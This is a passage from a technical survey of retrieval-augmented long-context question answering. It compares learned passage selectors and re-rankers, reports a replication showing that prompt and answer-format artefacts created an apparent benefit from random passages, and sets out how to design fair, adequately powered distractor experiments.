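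On comparison questions, the selector for Mistral-Nemo kept 0.6% of the text, about one passage, and the reader scored 46.3. With the single most similar passage, which is 0.5% of the text, the reader scored 9.7. Answering a comparison question requires at least two parts of the document, so either the 46.3 or the 0.6% is probably wrong.

The selector doesn't protect against questions that the text can't answer. On a set of these questions, which the model should decline to answer, the open models scored 84.9 with one passage, 64.3 with LDAR and 49.5 with the full context. When Shim and colleagues rewarded the selector for correct refusals, it learned to retrieve almost nothing, which guarantees a refusal but makes the system useless for questions the text can answer. A penalty on length had a similar effect, and accuracy fell.

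Selectors trained on LaRA carried over fairly well to HELMET's Wikipedia questions. The open models averaged 60.0 on HotpotQA with LDAR, 55.8 with five re-ranked passages and 44.2 with the full context. For the closed models, LDAR's lead over the full context was only 3.8 points, and on Natural Questions it was 2.0. Changing the retriever without retraining the selector was riskier. On comparison questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.1 with the full context, but 24.9 or 26.8 with a selector trained on one retriever's scores and run on another's, depending on which retriever was used for training.

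### Using the reader's own representations

LDAR depends on an outside retriever's scores, so it can't recover a gold passage that the retriever ranks among hundreds of others. UNREAL (Kinderman et al.) uses the reader model itself as the retriever and keeps all of the model's weights frozen.

The model first processes each chunk of about 140 tokens separately. UNREAL takes the vectors from one of the later layers (layer 42 of 52 in Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, an open NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters) and averages them in groups, leaving seven vectors per chunk.

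To form the query, the model processes a second input. It contains the five chunks that BM25 ranks highest, then the question, then 64 **retrieval tokens**. These are not words but learned vectors. Because they come last, the model's internal states at their positions can draw on both the question and the BM25 chunks. UNREAL averages these states into four groups and combines several layers with learned weights:

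u = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ q_ℓ,

where q_ℓ holds the states from layer ℓ and α_ℓ is that layer's weight. The score of chunk i is

s_i = Σ_a max_b ⟨u_a, k_{i,b}⟩,

where u_a is one of the query vectors, k_{i,b} is one of the chunk's vectors and ⟨ , ⟩ is their dot product. Each query vector finds its best match in the chunk, and the score is the sum of those matches.

A question with two parts might have the query vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). A chunk with vectors (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) matches both parts and scores 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. A chunk with vectors (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.1) matches only the first part and scores 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. If each chunk had a single averaged vector, the scores would be 1.0 and 0.9, reducing the difference from 0.7 to 0.1.

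The highest-scoring chunks then go back to the same model as ordinary text, in their original order, followed by the question. The model reads them from scratch and answers.

#### Training the query

Training changes only the retrieval tokens, the layer weights and one extra vector at the start of the query input. For Nemotron this comes to about 175,000 numbers, and for every model in the study it is under 500,000. The loss is contrastive, like part of the focused-learning loss:

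L = −(1/|O|) Σ_{j∈O} log [ exp(s_j/τ) / Σ_{i∈B} exp(s_i/τ) ].

Here O is the set of gold chunks for a question, B contains those chunks and the distractors, and τ is a temperature. The fraction is gold chunk j's share of the total weight. In the example above, if the first chunk is gold, the second is a distractor and τ is 0.5, the fraction is 0.80 and the loss is 0.22.

Kinderman and colleagues chose hard distractors by searching with the text of each gold chunk, discarding the ten closest results as probable near-duplicates, and using the next 500. This training does not use the reader's answers. UNREAL suits its reader only in that it searches among the reader's own representations, while LDAR learns directly from the reader's mistakes.

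#### Results on long contexts

UNREAL raised an older Nemotron model's score on NoLiMa from 1.0% with the full 128,000-token context to 24.83%, but three-quarters of the answers were still wrong. NoLiMa's questions share no keywords with the sentences that answer them, which should favour a selector like UNREAL. A language model can connect a question about who has visited Paris with a sentence about living beside the Louvre, but BM25 can't. The full-context score was only 1%, which puts the break-even recall close to zero, so almost any filter would have helped.

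Results on LV-Eval, a benchmark for question answering over long documents, are more typical. With contexts of 256,000 words, UNREAL raised Nemotron-3.5-Lightning's F1 from 49.97 to 54.66. On HELMET's retrieved passages, giving the reader model the full context remained a strong baseline, though UNREAL scored highest with both reader models in that test.

The largest gains came from searching a whole collection, where full reading is impossible. The reader received five chunks out of 21 million from Wikipedia. These are exact-match scores:

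| Source of the chunks | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 6.8 |
| BM25 | 39.1 | 6.4 |
| Best retriever with a re-ranker | 43.3 | 13.2 |
| UNREAL | 52.6 | 16.9 |
| Gold chunks only | 64.3 | 47.5 |

On HotpotQA, UNREAL closes 44% of the gap between the best conventional system and gold chunks alone. On MuSiQue it closes 11%, mainly because it still misses evidence. Its top ten included all the gold chunks for 73.2% of HotpotQA questions but only 14.4% of MuSiQue questions.

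Much of the advantage comes from the BM25 chunks in the query. Without them, the share of HotpotQA questions with complete evidence in the top ten falls from 72.9% to 56.7%, compared with 49.1% for the best conventional system. This makes sense for two-step questions. In the Mother Love Bone example, a BM25 chunk may name the singer as Andrew Wood, and the retrieval tokens can then look for his earlier band. A conventional retriever given the same first results might also gain, so the comparison may overstate what the internal representations contribute.

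The collection test is also in-domain, because Kinderman and colleagues trained on questions from all of its eight datasets. The competing retrievers were also trained on some of this data. NoLiMa and LV-Eval were not in the training mix, so the gains on them are better evidence of transfer.

#### Where this kind of selection stops working

UNREAL assumes that a few chunks contain everything needed to answer the question. Kinderman and colleagues limited their long-context tests to such questions and say that selection doesn't solve tasks that draw on a large part of the text. A few chunks would not be enough to summarise a novel, for example.

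UNREAL also loses accuracy on NoLiMa when it keeps too many chunks, because the extra ones distract the reader. With the gold chunk always present, adding chunks that UNREAL had retrieved lowered accuracy more than adding the same number of random chunks, and the gap grew as more were added. A selector built from the reader's own representations therefore has the same weakness as other strong retrievers. UNREAL uses a fixed number of chunks, but it could be combined with LDAR's method of varying the number by question.

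The full-context baseline was not trained against distractors. In Molfese and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning raised an untrained Qwen reader's HotpotQA score by 20 points, so part of UNREAL's lead might disappear against a trained reader. But the same training might equally help the reader use the selected chunks.

### What selection costs

A reader trained to resist distractors still has to process the whole context for every question. A selector adds its own computation but gives the reader less text to process.

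For UNREAL, most of the saving is in attention. A model that reads N tokens together compares nearly every pair of them, about 8 billion pairs for 128,000 tokens. In separate chunks of 140 tokens, it compares only pairs within a chunk, about 9 million. Kinderman and colleagues approximate the saving in arithmetic operations as

saving ≈ 2ΘλN + 2L_a d_a N² − 2Θ(m + x).

Θ is the number of weights the model uses per token, and λ is the share of its layers that the chunks skip because those layers are above the one that supplies the chunk vectors. L_a and d_a are the number and width of the attention layers. The last term is the extra work of rereading the m selected tokens and processing a query input of x tokens. Only the second term grows with the square of the length, so selection must save work once the text is long enough.

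For Nemotron with five selected chunks, m is 705, x is 910 and the break-even length is about 6,300 tokens. Across the three larger models, the break-even length ranges from about 4,000 to 18,000 tokens, varying with the model and the number of chunks. UNREAL's measured time to the first word of the answer was shorter than full reading's from roughly 32,000 tokens up, and its lead grew with length. Those timings leave out the small amount of time needed to score the chunks and assemble the prompt. These comparisons are only with full reading. An ordinary retriever with a few hundred million parameters would need less computation to encode the chunks, but it would find less of the evidence.

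Shim and colleagues timed whole answers to LaRA's location questions at 128,000 tokens:

| Method | Open models, seconds | Closed models, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| LDAR | 3.9 | 8.0 |
| Full context | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| Top 5 with a re-ranker | 18.4 | 22.6 |

LDAR is four times as fast as full reading with the open models. It saves almost no time with the closed ones, but a user who pays by the token would still pay for only half the text. The re-ranker is slower than reading everything. Its running time suggests that it scored far more than the five passages Shim and colleagues say it reordered, which would also explain why it beat the plain top five by over 11 points on these questions.

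Full reading takes less time per question when many questions concern the same document, because the system can store the model's intermediate results and reuse them. On LaRA, which has about ten questions per document, storing these results cut the average time for full reading from 15.4 to 4.3 seconds, close to LDAR's 3.9. Selection therefore saves the most time on documents that a user asks about only once.

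### A re-ranker trained on the reader's answers

LDAR learns how much of a ranking to keep but leaves the order alone. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*, train the order itself with a method called RRPO. (This is a different group from the one behind focused learning.) BM25 fetches 100 passages, and the re-ranker turns its scores into probabilities and picks passages one at a time. After each pick, a frozen Qwen2.5-7B answers from the passages chosen so far and earns the reward

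r = EM + F1 + Hit,

where Hit is 1 if the reference answer appears in the response and −1 if it doesn't. A perfect answer earns 3 and a completely wrong one −1. Training compares these rewards with those that the original re-ranker's choices earn, so the new re-ranker gains by improving on the old one.

The table gives exact-match scores with three passages for HotpotQA and five for AmbigNQ, a version of Natural Questions with less ambiguous wording:

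| Passages | HotpotQA | AmbigNQ |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 order | 24.23 | 20.33 |
| Original re-ranker | 28.24 | 35.51 |
| Re-ranker after RRPO | 30.03 | 36.56 |

The gains of 1.8 and 1.1 points are statistically reliable but much smaller than the gain from using a re-ranker at all. Another re-ranker improved by only 0.06 points on HotpotQA after the same training. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the main re-ranker gained 0.8 points with five passages but nothing with three. Wu and colleagues note that no re-ranker can recover evidence missing from the first 100 passages.

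Wu and colleagues credit the gains to feedback from the model that reads the passages, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of this feedback from that of training on the test domain. A re-ranker trained on gold labels for the same questions would be the natural control. They left it out because the retrieved passages have no such labels. Yet Kinderman and colleagues matched HotpotQA's labelled evidence to a Wikipedia collection of the same kind, so the control seems feasible.

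A re-ranker trained on one reader's answers also works for other readers. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen reader improved from 31.83 to 33.26 with the re-ranker trained on the 7B reader's answers, and to 33.09 with one trained on a 3B reader's answers. The 3B reader itself did slightly better with the 7B reader's re-ranker than with its own. This is consistent with Amiraz and colleagues' finding that passages which distract one model tend to distract others. Largely the same passages seem to be useful to all readers, though LDAR's results suggest that readers differ in how many passages they can handle.

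Two other selectors use the reader's answers differently. *Rethinking the Reranker* (2026) rewards sets of passages from which the reader is right only some of the time, on the grounds that passages which give the answer away encourage shortcuts. That goal suits producing training material better than answering a user's question. *Preview-Guided Memory* (2026) trains a selector for a reader that works through a text chunk by chunk and keeps a running memory. The selector learns first from labelled evidence and then from final answers, with an extra penalty when its choices make the reader miss a question it would have got right by reading the full text. Neither LDAR nor RRPO penalises that mistake separately.

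## What distractor experiments can and cannot show

Experiments on filtering and training often reach different conclusions because their designs differ. In the table below, "full" means the reader received the whole context, and "filtered" means it received only the passages a retriever, re-ranker or selector kept.

| Experiment | Readers | Context | Source of distractors | Gold guaranteed | Untrained reader | Trained reader |
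|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 6,000–8,000 tokens on average | Rest of the document, or Contriever | Yes | – | Full, filtered |
| Jin and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B and others | Up to 200 passages | e5, BM25, Contriever, random | In one test | Filtered | Filtered |
| Amiraz and colleagues | Llama 3, 3B and 8B | 5 passages | Retrieved, mined or written by a model | No | Filtered | Filtered |
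| Ding and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and others | 5 passages | Contriever | No | Filtered | Filtered |
| Qiu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Up to 32,000 tokens | Random, or five retrievers | Yes | Full, filtered | Full, filtered |
| Molfese and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 4,000 to a million tokens | A dense retriever, or rest of the document | Yes | Full, filtered | Full |
| *Lost in the Noise* | 8B and 30B | Mostly over 12,000 tokens | Random text, or written by a model | Most questions need none | Full | Full |
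| Gao and colleagues | 1B to 80B | 4,000–128,000 tokens | BM25, random, filler | Yes | Full, filtered | – |
| Du and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B and others | Up to 30,000 tokens | Essays, spaces, hidden text | Yes | Full | – |
| Liu | Five small models | Up to 32,000 tokens | Sentences from templates | Yes | Full | – |
| Shim and colleagues | Nine models | 32,000–128,000 tokens | Rest of the document | Yes | Full, filtered | – |

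None of these experiments tested both an untrained and a trained reader, each with and without the same filter. Wu and colleagues came close, but they had fine-tuned their plain reader too. Qiu and colleagues tested both kinds of reader but gave each a different filter.

The table leaves out the prompt, the limit on answer length and the scoring rule. Changing these can reverse a conclusion, as happened with a well-known result about random passages.

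### The dispute over random passages

Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, reported that adding random passages to the context can improve answers. They gave four small models 10,000 questions from Natural Questions, each with its gold passage. They then added either random Wikipedia passages or the passages that Contriever ranked highest among those without the answer. These are Llama-2-7B's scores, in per cent, with the gold passage right before the question:

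| Passages added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 14 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved distractors | 56.4 | 42.8 | 39.7 | 38.0 | 38.8 | 41.2 | 37.8 |
| Random passages | 56.4 | 48.6 | 50.3 | 52.2 | 56.8 | 58.6 | 55.9 |

One random passage lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, but 14 random passages raised it to 2.2 points above the score for the gold passage alone. MPT-7B gained up to 7.8 points, while Falcon-7B only lost accuracy.

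The headline gain of "up to 35%" comes from a more realistic test in which the retrieved passages might not include the gold passage. Llama-2 scored 18.7% with Contriever's top four passages and 25.3% with 15 random passages added, so the gain was 6.6 points, or about 35% of a low starting score. Adding sentences made of random words also helped, so the content of the added text was probably not the cause. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that extra text stops the model's attention from collapsing onto too few tokens.

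#### The replication

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, repeated the experiment and mostly got very similar scores. They then looked at what the models had written. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if no document contained the answer, and the software stopped every answer after 15 tokens. The prompt was plain text, without the chat template (the formatting normally placed around a user's message to a chat model).

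Mazuryk and colleagues changed these settings cumulatively, so each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it. The last row omits both the five-token instruction and the "NO-RES" option.

| Settings | Llama-2, gold only | Llama-2, 14 random added | Llama-3, gold only | Llama-3, 14 random added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt and limit | 60.9 | 61.0 | 14.6 | 67.9 |
| Chat template | 9.1 | 22.9 | 67.5 | 35.2 |
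| Limit of 100 tokens | 54.7 | 68.9 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| Simpler instruction | 81.3 | 78.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |

For Llama-3, the same 14 passages raise accuracy by 53 points under the original settings and lower it by 32 with the chat template. With all the changes, the passages lower both models' accuracy by about two points, and both models score much higher than before.

The failures behind these numbers have little to do with reading comprehension. Under the original settings with only the gold passage, 73.6% of Llama-3's outputs contained placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by a piece of the instruction. With the chat template, the models often began "The answer can be found in Document" and reached the 15-token limit before giving the answer. With the template and the longer limit, 51.7% of Llama-2's wrong answers with the gold passage alone contained "NO-RES".

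The scoring rule added errors because an answer counted as correct only if it contained a listed reference answer. One question was who the Yellow Rose of Texas is named after. The gold passage names Emily D. West, "also known as Emily Morgan", but the rule marked "Emily Morgan" wrong.

A simple formula shows how such failures can look like a benefit from noise. If f is the share of answers lost to formatting and a is the accuracy of the rest, then

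measured accuracy = (1 − f) × a.

If random passages lower a from 0.87 to 0.85 and f from 0.83 to 0.20, measured accuracy rises from 0.15 to 0.68, close to Llama-3's scores under the original settings, even though the model has become slightly worse at reading.

#### What the replication leaves open

With the simpler instruction, Mistral, Falcon3 and Qwen2.5 also lost between 0.2 and 2.6 points when given 14 random passages. Results varied more when the instruction let the model reply that it was unsure. Qwen2.5 then gained 2.2 points from the random passages, and Llama-2 lost 5.0.

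Mazuryk and colleagues also rule out compression as the cause, since the original study had stored the models' weights at only four bits each. Their own figures support this for MPT but not for Llama-2. At 16 bits and with the original prompt, Llama-2 scored 60.9% with the gold passage alone and 53.6% with 14 random passages, so the benefit had gone before anyone changed the prompt. (Another of their tables gives 61.0% for what seems to be the same setting, which is a further sign of how fragile these scores are.)

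They tested the new settings only on gold passages combined with random text. They repeated the realistic test, which produced the 35% figure, only under the original settings, and random passages again raised accuracy. In that test, Contriever's top four passages contained an answer for 47.8% of the questions, but Llama-2 answered only 18.7% correctly, so formatting failures could account for much of the gap.

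The 2024 study's less controversial finding has the same weakness. One retrieved distractor lowered Llama-2's score by 13.6 points, but the study measured this with the prompt that caused so many failures. Amiraz and colleagues later found that a hard distractor lowered scores by 6 to 11 points with newer models and a different prompt, so distractors do cause harm, though the 2024 figures may misstate how much.

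### Does a re-ranking gain survive a new answer format?

If the form of the answer can create a benefit from random text, it might also affect comparisons between retrieval systems. Du (2026), in *Which Reranking Conclusions Survive the Answer Interface*, tested this for one comparison, BM25 against a re-ranker called BGE-v2-m3. (This is not the Du of the hidden-filler experiment.)

The readers had to decide whether evidence supported or refuted a claim. The claims were 2,119 from RAGuard, a dataset with misleading evidence, and 1,000 from FEVER. For each claim, the reader saw the top three documents by BM25 or by the re-ranker, both drawn from the same pool. Du then varied three details of the answer format:

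- which of the two labels meant "supports"
- whether the labels were A and B or X and Y
- which option came first.

This gives eight formats that pose the same task. For each format z, the gain from re-ranking is

g(z) = ½ [Δ₊(z) + Δ₋(z)],

where Δ₊ and Δ₋ are the changes in accuracy on supported and refuted claims when the re-ranker replaces BM25. The variation across formats is the root-mean-square distance from the average gain ḡ:

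R = √( (1/8) Σ_z (g(z) − ḡ)² ).

If re-ranking gained four points in half of the formats and nothing in the others, ḡ and R would both be two points. Before running the readers, Du set 1.5 points as the smallest variation that would matter and named six combinations of dataset and reader for the main test. The results are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Dataset and reader | Average gain from re-ranking | Variation across formats |
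|---|---|---|
| RAGuard, Llama-3.1-8B | −0.2 (−1.2 to 0.8) | 0.5 (0 to 2.9) |
| RAGuard, Gemma-3-4B | 0.1 (−0.7 to 1.0) | 0.3 (0 to 1.5) |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0 (1.8 to 6.2) | 2.5 (0.1 to 5.7) |
| FEVER, Mistral-7B | 1.7 (−0.3 to 3.6) | 1.6 (0 to 4.5) |
| FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.5 (1.2 to 3.9) | 0.6 (0 to 3.1) |
| FEVER, Gemma-3-4B | 0.2 (−2.1 to 2.5) | 0.4 (0 to 2.9) |

The lower end of the variation interval is at most 1.5 points in all six cases, and no pair of formats gave reliably opposite results. But in five cases the upper end is between 2.9 and 5.7 points, which is as large as the gains. Du therefore concludes that the audit found no broad instability but did not prove stability. Only two of the six cases show a clear gain from re-ranking.

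The audit also excludes the failures that produced the random-passage effect. Du compared the reader's probabilities for the two labels, so an answer could not run out of tokens or turn into a refusal. When the readers generated free-form answers, as many as 79.3% of Mistral's were invalid. Swapping A for X is also a much smaller change than altering the instruction or the length limit.

Larger changes to the prompt do affect how well readers cope with retrieved text. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* that presenting the documents as tool output helped Claude models and hurt Qwen and GPT models. Comparing readers under a single prompt can therefore favour whichever model the prompt suits.

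### Design choices that bias the comparison

#### A guaranteed gold passage

When experimenters insert the gold passage themselves, the full context always contains the evidence, but a filter can still remove it. This comparison is fair for a single long document, which really does contain the evidence. For a collection of passages, it favours the reader without a filter, because in practice a retriever also has to assemble the "full" context and sometimes misses the gold passage. HELMET's question sets, which Molfese and colleagues used, have this design. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) describes how HELMET places gold passages at a random depth among hard negatives.

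*The Power of Noise* suggests how much it helps to guarantee that the gold passage is in the context. Llama-2 scored 38.0% with the gold passage and four retrieved distractors, and 19.2% with Contriever's top five passages, which might not include the gold passage. The two tests used different questions, but a gap this wide is mostly due to retrieval missing the evidence.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) deals with this by separating whether the evidence was available from whether the model used it. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, goes further by counting failures at each stage for 500 questions. Cutting the text into 80-token chunks and discarding very short ones destroyed the answers to 23 questions before any search took place, compared with three questions for 140-token chunks.

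Muthyam's results also appear to show distraction. Going from two retrieved chunks to five raised the share of questions with the right source from 72.6% to 83.4%, but F1 fell from 51.0 to 42.6. However, the reader, an older model, accepts only 512 tokens, and the average input with five chunks was 470. Some prompts must have come close to the limit or passed it, and truncation would remove the question, which is near the end of the prompt.

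#### Distractors that contain the answer

Most experiments label a passage as a distractor if it is not the marked gold passage or does not contain the reference answer word for word. Some of these passages support the answer anyway, as one did for Jin and colleagues' question about the wind in Nigeria, and each one gives the reader another chance to find the answer. If 1% of supposed distractors support the answer, a context with five of them has a 5% chance of including at least one that does, and a context with 50 has a chance of about 40%. The experiment then understates the harm of adding passages, most of all in long contexts.

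Word matching can also exclude too many passages. Muthyam points out that short answers such as "South" or "5,000" occur in many unrelated passages. A rule that excludes every passage containing the answer string will therefore remove some real distractors along with the useful text.

#### Pools built with the retriever under test

In Wu and colleagues' multi-document test, Contriever supplied the distractors and then filtered the documents. The gold document therefore came first only if Contriever ranked it above every passage in the whole collection that lacked the answer. In Cuconasu and colleagues' test set, Contriever's top passage contained an answer for only 25.0% of questions.

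This biases the comparison against filtering. It probably also explains why the filtered reader did no worse with 50 documents than with 10, since Contriever's strongest wrong candidates would already be among the first ten. Mining the distractors with several other retrievers would remove the bias. Jin and colleagues recommend testing a reader on the errors of the retriever it will work with. That is the right way to evaluate one complete system, but it is unsuitable for comparing a filter with training.

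#### One source for training and test distractors

A reader trained on distractors from one source may learn to recognise the source. Text written by a language model has characteristic phrasing, and a reader can lower its training loss by ignoring passages with that phrasing. If the test distractors come from the same model and prompt, the trained reader does well by ignoring them in the same way, which will not help with real documents. Parts of *Lost in the Noise* and of Amiraz and colleagues' training experiment have this problem, and in both it makes training look better.

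Reader models use such cues even without training. When Yang and colleagues hid their invented biographies in unrelated essays instead of among similar biographies, the task became 7.9% easier for Qwen2.5-7B-1M when it had to find one fact, and 28.3% and 88.9% easier in harder versions. Testing on naturally occurring distractors, or on ones from a second generator, would show how much of a training gain depends on the source of the distractors.

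#### Answers the reader already knows

A reader that fails to find the evidence may still answer from memory. If it uses the passage successfully with probability s and otherwise knows the answer with probability m, its accuracy is

s + (1 − s) × m.

Suppose a model answers a fraction m of the questions correctly from memory and the rest from the text with accuracy s, and distractors lower s from 0.9 to 0.7. If m = 0, overall accuracy falls by 20 points. If m = 0.5, it falls by 10 points, from 0.95 to 0.85. In general, the measured loss is (1 − m) times the drop in s. Larger models tend to know more, so they can look more resistant to distraction than they are. Memory also shrinks the measured benefit of any remedy.

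Questions about invented facts prevent the reader model from answering from memory. Yang and colleagues checked that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both failed such questions when the biographies were missing. For real questions, experimenters can report the closed-book score or separately analyse the questions that the reader gets wrong without any context.

### A fair test of both remedies

A fair comparison must include the missing combinations from the table of designs. It must also train each reader on the kind of input used in the test, because a reader fine-tuned on whole documents may handle short extracts badly.

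| Reader | Full context | Filtered context |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | No remedy | Filtering alone |
| Fine-tuned on full contexts with distractors | Training alone | Filter added later |
| Fine-tuned on filtered contexts | – | Filter with a reader trained for it |

The trained readers should learn from the same questions with similar amounts of computation. A fourth reader, fine-tuned only on gold passages, would show how much of the gain comes from learning the expected form of the answer. Ding and colleagues' near-zero exact-match scores for Llama-2-7B without fine-tuning suggest that this share can be large.

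For each combination, the experimenters should use separate validation questions to choose the prompt and the number of passages to keep. They should take the distractors from retrievers other than the filter. At least one test set should differ from the training data in subject, question type and source of distractors. Besides accuracy, they should report the filter's recall, accuracy with and without the gold passage, and the share of answers that were refusals or ran out of tokens.

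#### How many questions

Every system answers the same questions, so the analysis can concentrate on the questions where two systems differ. Let d be the share of questions that one system gets right and the other gets wrong, and δ the difference in accuracy. To detect δ with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

questions. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists.

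Suppose that 15% of questions change outcome and one system is two points better. It then wins 8.5% of the questions and loses 6.5%. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.15 − 0.0004) / 0.0004, or about 2,900 questions. Other differences need very different numbers:

| True difference | Questions needed if 15% change outcome | Questions needed if 30% change outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 11,800 | 23,500 |
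| 2 points | 2,900 | 5,900 |
| 3 points | 1,300 | 2,600 |
| 5 points | 460 | 930 |

Reliably detecting a two-point difference between two systems with accuracy near 50% would take about 9,800 questions per system if each answered a separate set. Even if both answer the same questions, a test of 500, the size of Wu and colleagues' multi-document set, can reliably detect only differences of about five points or more.

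Testing whether the effects of the two remedies add up takes still more data. The test subtracts the filter's benefit for the untrained reader from its benefit for the trained one. If the two benefits vary independently, detecting a two-point difference takes about 5,900 questions. A dataset with many questions per document, such as QuALITY, requires even more.

Adding test questions does not reduce the variation between training runs. If repeated runs of the same recipe differed with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Averaging five runs of each recipe would reduce that to about 0.6 points.

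### From a controlled test to ordinary use

Adding a passage and changing nothing else gives strong causal evidence of how that passage affects a given reader under a given prompt. Natural documents rarely provide such evidence, because harder questions may also come with longer or more confusing text.

The loss of accuracy in ordinary use also depends on how often such passages turn up. A hard distractor that lowers accuracy by 10 points when present lowers overall accuracy by half a point if it appears in 5% of contexts, and by six points if it appears in 60%. An experiment that puts hard distractors in every context can't show how often they appear in ordinary use, which depends on the documents and on what people ask. Cao and colleagues tested 11 models in practical retrieval setups and found them fairly robust overall, but with large differences between tasks.

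Artificial tests can still help to choose between models. Across 12 models, scores on Yang and colleagues' biographies correlated at 0.85 with scores on HELMET. The correlation was 0.56 for RULER, whose hidden facts are mostly unrelated to the surrounding text. With so few models, the 95% intervals are wide (roughly 0.55 to 0.96 for the biographies and −0.02 to 0.86 for RULER), so the advantage of realistic distractors is plausible but not certain.

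Nearly all of these experiments also put the evidence in one or a few passages. One of Yang and colleagues' tasks instead asks for any two people whose ages differ by a given number of years. No model they tested exceeded 30% at 128,000 tokens, and Qwen2.5-14B-1M, which was good at finding facts, struggled even at 2,000. Any biography could be part of the answer if paired with the right one, so a filter that scores passages one at a time has no basis for choosing which to keep.
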